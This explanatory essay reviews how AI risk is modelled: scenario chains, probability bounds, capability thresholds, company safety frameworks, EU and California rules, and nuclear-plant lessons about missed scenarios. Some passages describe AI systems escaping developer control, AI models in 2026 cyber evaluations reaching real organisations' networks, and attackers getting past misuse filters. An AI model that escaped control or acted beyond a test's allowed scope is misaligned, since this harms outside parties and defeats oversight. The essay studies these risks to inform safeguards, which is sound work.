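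The researchers paired small and large targets to find out whether AI lets attackers move up to better-defended victims. They found little sign of this for ransomware, where the number of groups attacking small companies rose while the number attacking large ones barely changed. For infrastructure, more attackers turned to large sites, especially with the most capable AI, but the number of successful attacks grew less there than at small sites.

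In the one scenario that both groups rated, the nine human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

### What multiplying leaves out

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Quantitative AI risk assessment* doubts that people learn much from multiplying these factors. If an attack became very profitable, the number of attempts might rise sharply, and each extra attack might eventually bring in less. The commenter would rather ask experts directly how much damage they expect.

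In the invented example, AI raises the average damage per attempt from $20,000 to $30,000. If the criminals' takings rise in proportion and attract another 50 groups, the total is $36 million instead of $24 million. If defenders respond by halving the damage from each attack and no new groups join, the total is $12 million.

Murray and colleagues concede that they don't model the link between the chance of success and the number of actors. Their estimates can still reflect it indirectly, because they ask experts how many actors there would be with AI at each level of capability, and the experts can take profits into account. But the finished model keeps the number of actors fixed when someone uses it to test a safeguard. If better defences lowered the chance of success at the first step back to 0.4, some of the actors that AI had attracted would presumably give up. The model leaves out this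 effect, so it understates what the safeguard achieves.

Murray and colleagues draw each scenario as a Bayesian network, the kind of model that Jackson and colleagues proposed for phishing. But the scenario networks contain only enough probabilities to calculate the overall chance of success, so nobody could use them to work out, for example, how learning that one step had succeeded should change the estimate for another.

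### Counting the cost of an attack

In April 2025, Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) announced a Google DeepMind framework for evaluating what AI could add to cyber attacks. According to Murray and colleagues, its developers chose representative attacks using more than 12,000 real incidents involving AI. Experts then identified the bottlenecks, which are steps that take at least 10% of an attack's total resources. The last stage measures how much AI reduces the resources needed for those steps.

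Suppose an attack has four steps, which cost $60,000, $30,000, $5,000 and $5,000. The first two are bottlenecks. An AI system that halves the cost of the first step reduces the total from $100,000 to $70,000, while one that makes the last step free reduces it only to $95,000. A capability evaluation can therefore concentrate on the first two steps.

The two approaches can differ on which steps matter, because costs add up while probabilities multiply. In a chain of probabilities, doubling any step's success rate doubles the risk, whatever the step costs. A cheap step that usually fails would therefore be important in Murray and colleagues' model but might not count as a bottleneck in DeepMind's.

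Unlike step probabilities, costs give some indication of how many attacks a group can attempt. A group with $1 million can afford 10 attacks at $100,000 each, or 14 at $70,000. To get from a lower cost to a level of risk, the assessor still has to estimate how many groups will respond and how much harm they will do. Murray and colleagues also object that cost combines money, time and knowledge, which are hard to convert into one unit. They accept that cost may give a simpler measure of uplift, and regard the two approaches as complementary.

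### Worms that destroy data

Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, built a model around a single bottleneck. A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. They estimate that two worms that locked or destroyed data in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively. Both relied on exploits, or tools for breaking into software, that the US National Security Agency had developed. A group called the Shadow Brokers leaked the exploits in April 2017, and both attacks came within two months.

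Halstead and Righetti call this an unusual natural experiment. Somebody suddenly removed one obstacle, and major attacks followed almost at once, which suggests that a lack of powerful exploits had been the main obstacle. This is closer to experimental evidence than most of the evidence available for AI risk models, though it consists of only two attacks. It is also weak evidence about lone hackers, because states have carried out the major worm attacks of recent years. The report bases its argument that individuals would be willing to release worms on the period from 1998 to 2005, when worms were easier to make and individual hackers regularly released them.

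Their model splits the risk into how capable attackers are, how willing they are to attack and how much damage they would do. For the AI scenario, they suppose a study finds that a quarter of moderately skilled hackers can develop such an exploit in three months of full-time work with AI. Expected damage from the first major worm then rises by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

They also asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) to estimate the overall risk directly, as the LessWrong commenter would prefer. The median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 was roughly three times as high with the AI capability as without it. Total expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Both approaches therefore put the increase in the billions, but they are not fully independent, because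 the respondents had read an earlier version of the report. Only 17 to 21 people answered each round of the survey.

Breaking the risk into parts revealed disagreements that researchers can now investigate. The respondents broadly agreed on the total damage but disagreed sharply about how willing states are to release worms and how capable mid-level hackers are.

The respondents answered between July 2025 and January 2026. The median expert expected AI to reach the capability in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model much better at developing exploits, came afterwards. Halstead and Righetti now consider both forecasts conservative and find it hard to rule out that a freely downloadable model at that level, without safeguards, would already meet their definition.

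### Lone attackers and epidemics

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated the risk that one person or a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. His model has six parameters: the number of people with a given level of training, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share whom the authorities or other obstacles would stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does.

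The AI scenario starts from a hypothetical test result. A randomised trial finds that AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and a panel of experts judges attack plans made with AI's help satisfactory. A trial like this measures what people can do with the AI system, so it needs fewer assumptions than a benchmark that tests the system alone, but it is slower and more expensive to run.

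| | Baseline (90% range) | With AI (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out an attack | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.9 million) |
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

In Righetti's model, AI raises the number of capable people elevenfold but the chance of an epidemic only about sevenfold. Righetti divides people into laboratory biologists with doctorates, other science and engineering graduates, and everyone else. In the baseline, he estimates that a biologist is ten times as likely as a graduate in the second group to try in a given year. Most of the people AI makes capable are not biologists, so on average they are less likely to try. He also assumes that AI doubles the share who try in the two less trained groups. Three groups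 were enough to include both effects, which a chain with one average figure for willingness would have missed.

The ranges overlap, and the top of the baseline range for an epidemic is above the central estimate with AI. Most of the uncertainty comes from inputs that are the same in both columns, such as the chance that an attack takes off. If that chance is higher than Righetti thinks, the figures in both columns rise. The ratio between them is therefore less uncertain than either figure alone, so the overlap doesn't mean that AI might make no difference.

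Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and made their own estimates. Their median estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. Righetti values the 12,000 extra deaths in his own estimate at about $100 billion a year, enough to count as "severe harm" under OpenAI's safety framework. He concludes that a system with these capabilities would probably need targeted safeguards. The central estimate supports that conclusion, but anyone who believed the low end of the range would need to know what the safeguards cost before accepting it.

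### Orders of magnitude instead of percentages

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) think that risks without precedent rarely justify a figure as precise as 0.15%. They ask assessors to choose a band instead, each covering roughly a factor of ten. Assessors start with the AI system's capabilities, its knowledge and what it can access, and trace how these could lead to harms in society. They also work backward from the harms. A workbook combines the bands into a report card and records the reasons for each choice.

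Murray and colleagues give the framework's formula for likelihood as

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Suppose the capability is certain to exist, the chance of misuse is between 1% and 10%, and the chance that misuse leads to harm is between 0.1% and 1%. The probability of harm is then between 0.001% and 0.1%, a hundredfold range. Each further step estimated in a tenfold band would widen the range by another factor of ten, so the result of a ten-step chain would be nearly useless. Bands suit a short formula, though like the National Risk Register's scores they can hide moderate changes.

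In exchange, an assessor can consider far more scenarios. Wisakanto and colleagues want to include indirect harms, such as those that spread through connected parts of society, and object to assessments limited to the most commonly discussed dangers. Murray and colleagues find the approach systematic but worry that it produces an overwhelming number of scenarios. An assessor could use bands to search widely and then build detailed models of the few scenarios in the highest bands, much as chemical companies follow a HAZOP with more detailed analysis.

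### What each design connects

| Design | Connections it includes | Connections it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues | From test scores to every factor, and from each attack step to the next | From the chance of success to the number of attackers |
| Flynn and colleagues | From the cost of each bottleneck to the cost of the attack | From cost to the number of attacks and the harm |
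| Halstead and Righetti | From type of attacker to capability and willingness | From the first major worm to later ones |
| Righetti | From training to both ability and willingness | From AI to the spread and death toll of an epidemic, in the main scenario |
| Wisakanto and colleagues | From capability to misuse to harm, including harm that spreads through society | Between the individual steps of an attack |

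### Extending the method to loss of control

Murray and colleagues have tested their method in depth only on cyber attacks. They believe it also applies to loss of control, in which developers cannot stop an AI system that is acting against their wishes, because such a scenario still has an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm.

Several inputs would change in a model of loss of control, because the AI system itself is the actor. The number of actors might become the number of copies running, and the number of attempts might become the number of opportunities each copy gets. Murray and colleagues note that a baseline also applies differently. Without the AI system there is no risk of losing control of it, so the whole risk is uplift, and experts have no past rate to start from.

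Copies of one system are also less independent than separate criminal groups. Suppose 100 copies each have a 1% chance of escaping control in a year. The formula gives an average of one escape a year. If the copies behave independently, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If they all behave alike, the chance is 1%, because either every copy escapes or none does. The average is often what a company needs to know about ordinary fraud, but the chance of at least one escape matters more for a catastrophe that could happen only once, and the formula doesn't provide it.

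## Ruling out a scenario without estimating its probability

Some of the ranges in these models span a factor of ten or more, so it's often unclear whether a risk is above or below a limit. But a company deciding whether to release an AI system may only need to show that a scenario's probability is below the limit, not how far below. This is the best argument for analysing scenarios separately, because a single step can be enough to limit the probability of a whole scenario.

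### The least probable step

A scenario happens only if all its steps happen. Call the steps A₁ to Aₙ and the scenario S. Whenever S occurs, every one of the steps has occurred too, so S can't be more probable than any of them:

P(S) ≤ min{P(A₁), P(A₂), …, P(Aₙ)}

The rule also works with the conditional probabilities in an event tree. The scenario's probability is their product, which can't be greater than the smallest of them because none is greater than 1. The steps of the network attack had probabilities of 40%, 25% and 20%, so the attack can't succeed more than 20% of the time. This bound is ten times the 2% given by the full calculation, but it requires only one of the three probabilities.

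Neither proof assumes that the steps are independent. Suppose a fifth of all attackers can do every step of a five-step attack and the rest can't do any. Tests on a random sample of attackers would show a 20% success rate at each step. Multiplying the five rates gives 0.032%, but the true success rate would be 20%, which is 625 times as high and equal to the bound.

A bound of zero is the most useful kind, because if the attackers can't do one of the steps at all, the number of attempts doesn't matter. If the lowest figure for any step is one in 1,000 and criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, as many as 10 a year could succeed on average, so the company still has to estimate the number of attempts.

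A developer can therefore try to show that its AI system is unable to help with a step that attackers can't do by themselves. The system then can't make the scenario possible, however good it is at the other steps. Using this argument to justify a release takes four premises:

1. The scenario requires the step, and the attackers have no other way to do it.
2. If the system could help with the step, the developer's test would have revealed it.
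3. Any errors in the assessment make the risk look larger, not smaller.
4. Keeping each scenario under a limit also keeps the total risk acceptable.

### Is the step necessary?

If an AI system can't write software that locks a company's files, a criminal group that already has such software can still use the system to get into the network. In the earlier example, doubling the chance of getting in added $500,000 a year to the expected cost of the worst outcome, and it would add the same amount even if the system couldn't do a later step.

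Whether a step limits the risk therefore depends on who the attackers are. A system that can't guide untrained people through laboratory work may still help a team of biologists, who can already do that work but might get stuck on another step.

When attackers have several ways to do a step, the developer has to rule out all of them. If five routes each succeed at most 1% of the time, the upper limit for the step is 5%, and any route missing from the list could raise it.

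### Would the test have revealed the ability?

Testers can fail to bring out an ability that a system has, and even a well-run test leaves some doubt because the number of trials is limited. A system with a 2% success rate has a 13% chance of failing 100 independent trials in a row, so 100 failures can't rule out that rate. A 2% success rate would be enough for a criminal who can automate thousands of attempts. The evidence is stronger if the system also fails much easier versions of the task.

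*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) makes a broader objection to the literature on safety cases for advanced AI. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The paper argues that this literature tends to treat a system as safe because its developer can't find problems at deployment. When engineers judge whether an aircraft is safe, they rely on the decisions its designers made to reduce the chance of harm, as well as on the fact that it didn't crash during tests.

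Feakins and colleagues also criticise a published example that cites evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but gives no argument connecting the two. Such an argument would have to explain why attackers need the tested step and why the test was sensitive enough.

One suggestion is that developers could change how they train a model to limit its dangerous capabilities. They would then have a reason to expect the model to fail a weapons test, which would make a failure more convincing evidence that the model lacks the capability.

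### Do the errors fall on the safe side?

The bound treats every other step as certain, so mistakes about those steps can't make the risk look too small. Risk assessments for fuel plants assume unfavourable weather for a similar reason. However, underestimating the chance of success at the limiting step can make the bound too low. Suppose testers conclude that attackers succeed at that step at most 0.1% of the time, when the true figure is 5%. If the remaining steps together have a 10% chance of success, the attack works 0.5% of the time, five times the supposed maximum.

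A safety margin can allow for such errors. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) recommends wider margins where measurements are less accurate and where the risk is more severe. The paper sets out the conclusions of a meeting that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held with experts from government, industry, academia and civil society.

A developer can also assume that a system has a dangerous capability unless tests rule it out. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes the company doing this. Its evaluations included tests by experts and trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. They could not rule out that the model gave enough help to require a stricter set of safeguards, known as ASL-3, so Anthropic released it with those safeguards. If Opus 4 lacked the capability, the error led to some unnecessary restrictions.

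### Do small risks add up?

If each of 200 sequences has a probability of 10⁻⁵ a year, the total can be as high as

200 × 10⁻⁵ = 2 × 10⁻³ a year,

or once in 500 years instead of once in 100,000. The chance that at least one of them happens can't exceed this sum, whatever the dependence between them. But a limit on each scenario limits the total only if the number of scenarios is also limited.

Aviation regulators derived their limit from a rough count of possible failure conditions. Nobody has a comparable count for AI, and any such count would depend partly on how the analyst divides up the scenarios. An attack on the power grid with a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year would exceed a limit of 10⁻⁵. If the analyst splits it into attacks on ten regions, each with a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁶, all ten fall below the limit, although the total risk is the same.

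Even 200 impossible scenarios add nothing to the total risk, and one missing ability can rule out every scenario that depends on it. But when a developer accepts many scenarios because each is rare, their small probabilities add up.

It also arises when several companies each accept a small risk. Caputo and colleagues note that discussions usually concern one company's risk management, while society bears the risk from all companies. If ten companies each added 0.1 percentage points to the annual chance of a disaster, together they would add about one percentage point. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that some companies' policies measure risk relative to competitors. For example, Anthropic's May 2025 policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer had the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection,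 because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small.

### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

Developers apply this kind of argument through capability thresholds. As long as tests show that a system is below a threshold, the developer treats the scenarios tied to that threshold as ruled out, or as adding an acceptably small risk, and doesn't require the corresponding safeguards. This works only if the threshold is set at the right level.

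*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests starting with a limit on risk itself. British nuclear regulators, for example, treat the risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 10⁻⁴ per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 10⁻⁶. An AI company or regulator could set a similar limit, use a risk model to find the capability at which a system would exceed it, and make that capability the threshold.

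In the network attack, let *p* be the chance that a group gets into the network. The expected cost of the worst outcome is

10 × *p* × 0.25 × 0.2 × $5 million = *p* × $2.5 million a year

Without the AI system, *p* is 20% and the cost is $500,000. If society is willing to accept $750,000, *p* may rise to 30%. The developer would look for the test score at which groups get in 30% of the time and set the threshold somewhat below it.

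The threshold is correct only as long as the other numbers are. If the system attracts newcomers and the number of attempts doubles to 20, the cost becomes *p* × $5 million. Even if *p* stays at 20%, that is $1 million, so the system would exceed the risk limit without crossing the capability threshold.

Koessler and colleagues still recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds and let risk estimates inform decisions but not determine them, because estimates of AI risk are highly unreliable. They also warn that a strict limit on risk could encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. Capability thresholds have a similar weakness, since a company that writes its own can also redefine them.

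### Anthropic's thresholds for weapons

Anthropic has separate capability thresholds for producing known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and new ones (CB-2). It treats Claude Opus 5, released in 2026, as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. The company therefore still argues that the model is unable to help with new weapons, but no longer argues this for known ones.

The argument about new weapons has become harder to make. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the CB-2 threshold had not been reached, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

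These two findings are compatible because of how Anthropic defines CB-2. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an outside record by ConductAtlas, describes how Anthropic reworded the threshold in its safety policy. The threshold used to concern help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Now a model reaches CB-2 only if it could replace world-leading specialists in developing a new weapon from start to finish. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but on a plain reading the new definition is harder to meet, since a model could greatly speed up a capable team's work without being able to replace those specialists. A model below CB-2 may therefore still raise the risk of new weapons.

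Anthropic reached the same conclusion about a later model, Mythos 5.1, after automated tests and human evaluations. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that the assessment depends heavily on labour-intensive human evaluations. The newest automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of, which involved designing RNA sequences, dated from May 2026. Human evaluations may be better evidence about real attackers, but they are hard to repeat for every new model.

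A company can rule out a capability with less work by comparing a new model with one it has already assessed. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 was below its threshold for automating AI research because it was less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. If Mythos 5 is below the threshold and the evaluations cover the relevant abilities, Sonnet 5 must be below it too. But a mistake about Mythos 5 would carry over to every model Anthropic compares with it. A weaker model can also pose a greater risk if it has more users or weaker safeguards.

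A test can no longer rule out a capability once models pass it. *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model reached the top of many tests, so the company had to rely partly on judgement when it concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. The summary also describes a February 2026 change to Anthropic's policy, which gave less weight to yes-or-no thresholds and more to overall assessments of risk.

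### After the capability appears

Once a system can do the dangerous step, the developer must limit the scenario another way. Stelling and colleagues describe two alternatives to arguing that a system is unable to cause harm. A control argument is that safeguards would prevent the harm even though the system is capable of it. An alignment argument is that the system is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. A system's failure on a capability test can't support an alignment argument, because the test doesn't measure what the system would try to do.

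For misuse, developers mostly rely on safeguards. Anthropic treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities and released it with the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Opus 5. An attacker who wants the model's help has to get past those protections, so the scenario can't be more probable than an attacker getting past them.

A safeguard rarely lowers the bound on a scenario's probability to zero, as a model's inability can, so the developer has to estimate how likely the safeguard is to fail over a whole attack, not just on one request. Suppose a filter lets through 1% of harmful requests and each request is an independent try. An attacker who makes 200 requests has an 87% chance of getting at least one answer. If the developer bans the attacker after 10 requests, the chance falls to about 10%, provided that the attacker can't open another account.

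### Requirements in the EU and California

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, leaves room for simple arguments. Signatories accept that they will often need state-of-the-art methods "unless systemic risk can be conclusively ruled out" with less advanced ones. "Conclusively" is a high standard, and a model's failure on a single benchmark would hardly meet it.

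Under the Code's measures, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, companies must develop "appropriate" scenarios for each systemic risk, but the Code does not specify how many or how detailed they must be. Measure 3.3 requires companies to build on those scenarios when they model the risk. They must then estimate the probability and severity of harm, but the estimate need not be numerical. It can be a word such as "moderate", a pair such as "unlikely" and "high" impact, or a range of percentages and euros. The Code does not explicitly require a full causal model.

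To decide whether a risk is acceptable, companies normally define tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must add a safety margin to allow for later improvements in the model, tests that miss some of its abilities, and safeguards that people get around. Each risk must be acceptable, and so must the overall risk, since small risks add up. But it is hard to see how a company could add a "moderate" cyber risk to an "unlikely" biological one.

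California's law requires less. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they set and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model. These requirements don't mention scenarios or probability estimates. An analysis by the California State Assembly says the law takes a "very light-touch approach" that focuses on transparency.

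SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk names three broad types of scenario: a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or it evades the control of its developer or user. To count, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If an AI system committed 10,000 separate thefts of $200,000 each, the total loss would be $2 billion, but no single incident would be large enough to meet the definition.

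### How companies justify their thresholds

Stelling and colleagues scored the published frameworks of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria, most of which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. On risk modelling, Meta scored 41% and xAI 31%, while the other ten scored between 4% and 29%.

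Meta earned its score partly by publishing scenarios, such as an automated break-in at a company whose network follows the best security practices. xAI described five steps by which someone could use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon. The reviewers call this list the only risk model published in any of the frameworks. An outsider can check such a list for a step that an AI system is unable to help with. No company published probability or severity scores for its risk models.

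The reviewers also looked for evidence that each company's thresholds and safeguards together keep the risk below a stated limit. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%, and half the companies scored 10% or less. Many thresholds depend on undefined phrases such as "meaningful uplift". No company set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a limit on how often attackers may get past them. Without that information, outsiders can't tell how much risk remains from a system below a threshold, or from one above it that has safeguards.

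The review covers only what companies wrote in their frameworks, so some companies may do better work internally. The percentage scores involve judgement, and the reviewers' organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that the reviewers assessed. Readers can check the absence of published probabilities against the documents, so that finding is firmer than the scores.

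### When qualitative scenarios are enough

Caputo and colleagues would estimate risk numerically wherever possible. They consider cyber attacks a good candidate for this, because records of past attacks provide a baseline and minor harms will probably appear before major ones. If an estimate would have unacceptably large error bars, they recommend qualitative scenarios instead. If scenarios don't work either, they would use thresholds based only on capabilities.

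They expect numbers to be hardest to produce for loss of control, damage to the information environment and violations of fundamental rights. For such risks, a developer would choose a set of representative scenarios. The highest tier would mean that a scenario had fully happened, and lower tiers that parts of it had. This could work for harms that develop gradually, such as a loss of trust in the news, but it would give little protection against a disaster that happens without visible warning.

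Their order of preference seems to conflict with Koessler and colleagues' advice to rely mainly on capability thresholds, but both groups want to set the thresholds using a model of how harm occurs. The better approach for a particular decision depends on the test results. If a system clearly lacks an ability that a scenario requires, a written scenario and a good test may be enough, and a probability estimate would add little. If the system has the ability and only a filter prevents the harm, the decision depends on the filter's failure rate, which a written scenario can't provide.

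## Scenarios missing from the list

A test can rule out a scenario only if somebody has thought of the scenario. A list is complete if it includes every scenario that contributes noticeably to the risk:

total risk = risk from listed scenarios + risk from missing scenarios

An assessor can estimate the risk only from listed scenarios, so a missing scenario adds nothing to the calculated total, as if it were impossible. Suppose five listed accidents cost $200,000 a year each and an unlisted one costs $4 million a year. The true total is $5 million a year, but even a perfect estimate of the five listed accidents gives only $1 million. Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category replaces the zero for missing scenarios with a guess, but the listed accidents provide little evidence about how large that guess should be.

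### Why scenarios go missing

A scenario can be missing because nobody thought of it, because somebody wrongly dismissed it as not credible, or because it falls outside the scope that the assessors chose. For example, the NRC uses "risk" in its assessments to mean the risk of accidents, so they exclude deliberate sabotage. Leaving a scenario out of scope does little harm if readers know about the omission and somebody else covers the scenario.

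In 2010 the NRC staff acknowledged that integrated safety analyses (ISAs) had missed some accidents that analysts had not thought of and others that they had wrongly dismissed. The staff doubted that probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) was any better in principle, because the search for accidents is essentially the same in both.

This argument is convincing for accidents nobody imagined, but less so for accidents analysts wrongly dismissed. The staff noted that detailed peer review, which reactor PRAs have had, might have caught some of those mistakes. Nobody had done such a review of the ISAs, partly because fuel plants keep their designs secret. The NRC's own reviews were partial, and the summary a plant submits typically doesn't list everything its analysts dismissed. The staff therefore thought that plants and inspectors might keep discovering overlooked accidents.

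### Uranium in a scrubber

Six years later, Westinghouse discovered one at its fuel plant near Columbia, South Carolina. The plant has a scrubber, which sprays liquid through exhaust gases to remove chemicals and particles. In May 2016, workers opened it for its annual cleaning and removed 197 kg of material from the inlet. The plant's engineers at first believed the material contained little uranium. According to *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Augmented Inspection Team Report No. 70-1151/2016-007* (2016), it contained 87.5 kg of uranium, three times the plant's limit of 29 kg for the inlet. That limit was the smallest mass that could sustain a chain reaction under ideal conditions.

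The plant's analysts had asked a series of "what if" questions and listed seven accident scenarios, several of which involved too much uranium collecting in the scrubber. But they had considered only a sudden accumulation, not a slow one. They assumed that little uranium would reach the scrubber and that most of it would dissolve in water.

The safeguards depended on the same assumptions. A spray was supposed to keep deposits from forming, and staff tested the liquid every month for uranium. The deposits were mostly insoluble, so the spray did not remove them and the tests did not detect them. The NRC staff had warned in 2010 that unexpected precipitation (solids forming out of a solution) was among the events that analysts find hard to assess.

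Workers at the plant had already seen evidence against the assumptions. In 2004, more uranium than expected had collected in the plant's incinerator. In March 2015, workers recorded 64 kg of material in the ducts leading to the scrubber, but nobody told the plant's criticality specialists.

Nobody was hurt. Westinghouse told the NRC that the uranium had remained in a safe configuration throughout, and later calculated that the scrubber could have held another 310 kg before exceeding the safety limit in its licence. The NRC inspectors disagreed. They calculated that there was enough uranium for a chain reaction if somebody had gathered it into a more compact shape. They thought most of it had probably ended up in a trough with a safe shape "by luck and not by design".

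After the cleaning, the scrubber collected another 5 kg of uranium in its inlet in six weeks of operation. At that rate, it would have passed the 29 kg limit in about eight months, so annual cleaning was not enough. Westinghouse had chosen that interval because it assumed little uranium would accumulate.

NRC's *Report on Lessons Learned from Uranium Accumulation in Scrubber/Ventilation System* (2017) recommends clearer guidance for reviewers on checking the technical reasons for calling an accident low-risk. It also recommends that inspectors visit every process that could have serious consequences within a set period, however small the risk seems. Harrison and Smith's *Perceived Low Risk Processes Can Be Important* presents the uranium accumulation as a lesson for regulators. By September 2017, the agency's action plan listed the guidance for reviewers as a high priority. NRC (2017) also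 mentions a possible revision of the agency's standard review guide.

A plant can still have good reasons to dismiss a scenario. In April 2026, Westinghouse reported a possible accident that it had not analysed, this time involving the Columbia plant's cooling-water drains. According to a notice reproduced in WISE Uranium Project's *Nuclear Fuel Fabrication*, the company inspected the pipes with a camera, calculated how the water flowed, and withdrew the report after concluding that a chain reaction there was not credible. That conclusion could be wrong, but others can check the evidence for it.

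### An accident that regulators had ruled out

Columbia's analysts missed one way for a criticality accident to happen. In its licensing review of a fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, the regulator dismissed such accidents altogether, finding "no possibility of criticality accident occurrence due to malfunction and other failures" (NRC, 2000).

On 30 September 1999, workers at Tokaimura dissolved more than 16 kg of uranium oxide and poured it into a tank whose shape allowed a chain reaction. Uranium-235, the form that splits most readily, made up 18.8% of the uranium, compared with the 3–5% they usually handled. The reaction continued for about 20 hours. Two of the three workers received fatal doses of radiation, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Tokaimura Criticality Accident 1999*.

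No equipment failed in the accident, so even a thorough list of equipment failures would not have included it. The regulator's conclusion relied heavily on workers following approved procedures, but the company had let them take shortcuts to save time.

Ruling out the accident also made the response worse. The regulator had not required an alarm for chain reactions, and the plant was not in the national plan for nuclear disasters. At first, people at the site did not know whether a chain reaction had happened or was still going on, and the NRC staff think this may have exposed three emergency workers to radiation. The accident began at 10:30 a.m., but several workers at a nearby timber yard did not hear that they should leave until about 3 p.m.

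### The explosion at Buncefield

A list can include the right initiating event but underestimate its consequences. At the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, planners had treated a large fire in a pool of spilled fuel as the worst credible accident. On 11 December 2005, a petrol tank overflowed because its level gauge had stuck and a separate switch that should have stopped the flow failed. The petrol formed a vapour cloud that spread beyond the depot and exploded, injuring more than 40 people.

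The depot had the switch because its designers knew that a tank might overflow, but they did not foresee how much harm an overflow could do. An assessor who similarly underestimates the harm from a scenario puts it in too low a category of harm and may then accept weaker safeguards.

### When the test causes the harm

In 2026, AI models undergoing cyber evaluations reached the computers of real organisations, so the tests themselves became a source of harm. Murray and colleagues' nine cyber scenarios, published the year before, all begin with human attackers, from amateurs to states, who choose to misuse an AI system. Halstead and Righetti's model of computer worms also begins with attackers. Neither includes an AI system that goes beyond a test run by an evaluator who means no harm.

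The general danger was already known. California's SB 53 covered cyberattacks that an AI system carries out without meaningful human oversight, and Wisakanto and colleagues had warned that AI systems might pursue their objectives in ways their designers did not anticipate. The omission was mostly a matter of scope, since Murray and colleagues' cyber models covered only misuse.

To include this scenario, an assessor would count test runs as initiating events. If a company makes 50,000 test runs a year and one in 10,000 reaches a real network (both figures are invented), five runs a year reach one. Restricting who may use the finished system would not help, because the harm occurs before release. More testing would reduce uncertainty about other scenarios but create more opportunities for this one.

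### Searching more systematically

One remedy is to sort scenarios into categories and look for gaps. An outsider can go through Murray and colleagues' 560 combinations of actor, target and kind of attack and ask why they left out a particular one. But if every actor in the table is a human attacker, none of the 560 combinations will cover an accident during an evaluation.

Wisakanto and colleagues start their search with the AI system instead of an attacker, and ask what hazards each of its capabilities, areas of knowledge and kinds of access could create. Jackson and colleagues note that the method also covers how these aspects interact, and that both competence and incompetence can create hazards. An assessor who combined "can break into computers" with "has access to a network" could identify the evaluation accident without imagining a criminal. The drawback is that the method takes a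 lot of work, since ten capabilities, ten kinds of access and ten areas of impact already give 1,000 combinations.

Even a systematic search may miss scenarios. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that AI systems can fail in new ways that are not in any standard diagram. They compare modelling an advanced AI system to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running. They recommend leaving a generous margin in the estimate for risks that nobody can foresee. That margin, like the "other" category, has to come from judgement.

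Nancy Leveson and her colleagues at MIT developed another approach, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which starts from inadequate control. The analyst names the losses to prevent, then draws a diagram of who or what controls each process and what information the controller gets back. For each action the controller can take, the analyst asks what would happen if the controller:

- did not take the action when it was needed;
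- took it when it would cause harm;
- took it too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- stopped too soon or continued too long.

The analyst then asks why the controller might do any of these things. One common reason is that the controller has a mistaken picture of the process.

At Columbia, cleaning the scrubber was one such action. An analyst who asked what would happen if staff cleaned it too late would also ask how they would know when to clean it. A test of the liquid could not detect solid deposits. But this question is easier to ask in hindsight, and an analyst who also believed that the uranium would dissolve might have accepted the test.

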